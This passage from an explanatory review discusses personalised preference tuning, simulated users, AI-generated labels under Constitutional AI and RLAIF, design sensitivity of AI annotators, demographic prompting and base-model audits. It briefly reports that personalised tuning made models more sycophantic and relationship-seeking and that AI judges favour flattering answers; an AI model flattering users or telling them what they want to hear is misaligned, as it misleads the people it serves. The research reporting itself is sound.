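Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalised tuning with the people whose preferences they had used to train it. Two years after the original study, they brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries. Each participant talked to four chat models without knowing which was which:

- the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with no further training
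- the same model tuned with DPO on everyone's PRISM comparisons
- the same model tuned on those comparisons with personal settings for each participant
- a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters that received a description of the participant in its prompt

The personal settings consist of ten learned vectors, or lists of numbers, which the model processes before the user's prompt as if they were extra words. Each person's vectors are a weighted mixture of components that all users share. The training loss is

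α · (DPO loss with the user's vectors) + (1 − α) · (DPO loss with generic vectors)

where α sets the balance between the two. A new user gets the generic vectors, so the model isn't personalised for people who haven't supplied any preferences.

| Chat model | Chosen as best after the first response | Average rating relative to the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
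| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| No further tuning | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Participants gave the ratings on a 100-point scale after longer conversations. Pooled tuning achieved about three quarters of the gain from personalised tuning. The remaining 1.5-point difference was statistically significant, but participants were not significantly more likely to rank the personalised model first.

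People may still want different answers despite this small difference. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may have learned what people who ask about particular topics tend to prefer. If participants returned to their earlier topics, the model could adapt to them without being told who they were.

Some of the improvement also came from longer responses. The tuned models' first responses were 71 characters longer on average, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, personalised tuning kept a significant advantage over the untuned model, while pooled tuning's advantage shrank more.

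#### What personalised tuning costs

Tuning increased the models' sycophancy by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale scored by GPT-5.4. It also increased relationship-seeking, such as claiming shared experiences, by 0.63 points. Participants tended to rate responses higher when they had more of either trait, even after the researchers controlled for length. A method that follows each user's choices more closely may therefore also train a model to tell that user what they want to hear.

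Personalisation avoids some disagreements between groups without resolving them. Two people could ask the same political question and each receive the answer they already favoured. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that predicting one person's preferences accurately doesn't show that a model represents the range of views in a population.

The method also requires a developer to keep a record of each user's preferences. Methods that collect preferences directly, such as through ratings of responses, received an average acceptability score of 74.2 out of 100 from participants. Methods that infer preferences from information such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 52.5.

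Testing the method on 530 real people was fairly cheap. Paying them £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes each would cost about £5,500, excluding recruitment fees, software and model training.

#### Simulated users

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users, which are cheaper still. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to play that person. In one test, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In another, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

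The overall rankings were close to those of the real participants, although the first test reversed the top two models. But GPT-4o identified an individual's favourite only 40% of the time from the real conversations and 32% of the time from its own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, which is a rough upper limit for GPT-4o's accuracy.

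GPT-4o also favoured models that appeared early in its prompt. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last model best 7% of the time. Real participants ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Because the researchers randomised the order, this bias mainly added noise to the rankings.

The simulated users also avoided subjects that real participants raised, such as abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Tests with simulated users could therefore miss biases on some of the questions where people disagree most.

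### Replacing annotators with a language model

Under Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a developer writes principles and asks a language model which of two responses fits them better. Those judgments become labels for training a reward model. In the antibiotics example, the developer might write one principle telling the model to choose the response that is safer for the patient, and another telling it to choose the more compassionate one.

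Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared AI and human labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old. They showed the AI judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaged its preferences to reduce position bias. They then trained two reward models from the same small language model, one on the AI labels and one on the human labels, and used each to train a chat model.

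People found a chat model trained on AI labels about as helpful as one trained on human labels. They preferred the AI-labeled model in 52% of direct comparisons, which was not significantly different from half. In a separate test, they judged 88% of its responses harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

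This is good evidence that AI labels can work as well as human labels on average, but it doesn't show whether they work equally well for different groups. The harmlessness rate doesn't measure unnecessary refusals, so a chat model that refused every request could get a perfect score.

Written principles make the standard easier for outsiders to examine and for developers to revise, but the judging model still has to interpret them. If one judge supplies all the labels, its biases affect every pair, as a single contractor's would, and collecting more labels from that judge would not correct them.

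AI judges can also have stronger biases than people. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that commercial language models prefer flattering answers more than people do. Developers can add training pairs in which the answer with an unwanted feature is rejected, but this corrects only some of the resulting biases in a reward model.

#### The same judge can give different labels

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested how much AI labels depend on task design. Seven language models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 designs. The designs varied in whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

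When a model repeated the same task, the median agreement between its labels was 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between designs was lower, at 0.76. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

Task design also affects human labels, but in Reiter and colleagues' comparison it affected the models' labels more. Across designs, the share of tweets labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much for the models as for people, and the share labelled as hate speech varied 1.9 times as much. The comparison used only the six designs that didn't ask for confidence, because the human annotators weren't asked for it. These ratios are approximate because the human and AI designs were not identical.

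Testing a design on people doesn't reliably predict how it will affect a language model. When offensive language and hate speech were asked about together, the share of tweets that people called offensive fell by 6.0 percentage points, but the share for the models rose by 2.7 points.

The judges labelled single tweets rather than choosing between responses, so some of this variation might cancel out in preference pairs. Reiter and colleagues did not train any models on the labels, so their study did not test the effect on a reward model or chat model.

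#### Asking a model to imitate a group

A developer might try to make AI labels more varied by telling the AI judge to answer as a Black woman or an older man. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this by having 23 open models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings that real members of each group gave.

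Without a demographic description, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding one had little effect on instruction-tuned models on average, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Agreement rose with White people and men but fell with Black people, Asian people and women.

The losses were greatest for offensiveness. The researchers measured similarity much as Elle measured alignment, with 1 meaning identical ratings. Asking instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person lowered their similarity to Black annotators by 0.074, which is equivalent to about 30% of a model's answers moving one step further from that group's. Asking them to answer as a Black woman lowered similarity by 0.087.

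The models often exaggerated differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but asking the models to answer as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but asking the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. A developer who used these labels to represent women would mostly add a difference that the real annotators did not show.

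Models that had only been pretrained moved closer to every group's ratings when given a description. But they are not an easy replacement for instruction-tuned models, because they matched human ratings less well without descriptions, and the improvement from adding descriptions was much smaller than that gap.

Longer demographic descriptions don't reliably help. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available traits on five models and five tasks. When descriptions helped at all, agreement with people usually peaked at one to three traits. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no description.

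Some of that peak may be due to chance. The toxicity data had eight traits, which form 28 pairs but only one complete set, so the best pair is more likely to look good by luck than the complete set is. Even so, the results give developers little reason to expect more accurate labels from a fuller description.

These findings support recruiting people from a group to learn what it prefers, even though this costs more and requires developers to protect their personal information. Language models can still label cases where people broadly agree, while human annotators check a sample from each group.

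### Choosing or auditing the base model

Before paying for preference labels, a developer could ask several language models the same questions about values and compare their answers. This would require little computing and no personal information about annotators. Christian and colleagues' experiments suggest that the comparison could give useful warnings of bias, because Gemma and Llama already differed over "love" and "freedom" before reward training.

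The developer would need to audit the exact version used to build the reward model, since instruction tuning can change a model's leanings. Most of the pretrained judges that Occhipinti and colleagues tested were closest to the oldest annotators, while most of the instruction-tuned judges were closest to the youngest. The audit should also include full answers, because a preference for a single word may not carry over to practical advice.

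An audit can find only the biases it tests for, and there may be no neutral base model to choose. Picking a base model for its values could also make the reward model less accurate on maths and safety, since the base model affects those too.

A reward model built on a carefully chosen base model would still learn from biased labels, and collecting more labels doesn't always remove a bias inherited from the base model. Building the chat model from a different model family than the reward model would reduce the risk that both models inherit a bias the audit missed, but reinforcement learning worked less well with such pairings in Malik and colleagues' tests.

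On this evidence, auditing is still only a proposed remedy. Christian and colleagues measured differences between base models, but they did not use those measurements to choose one and then test whether it produced a less biased chat model.
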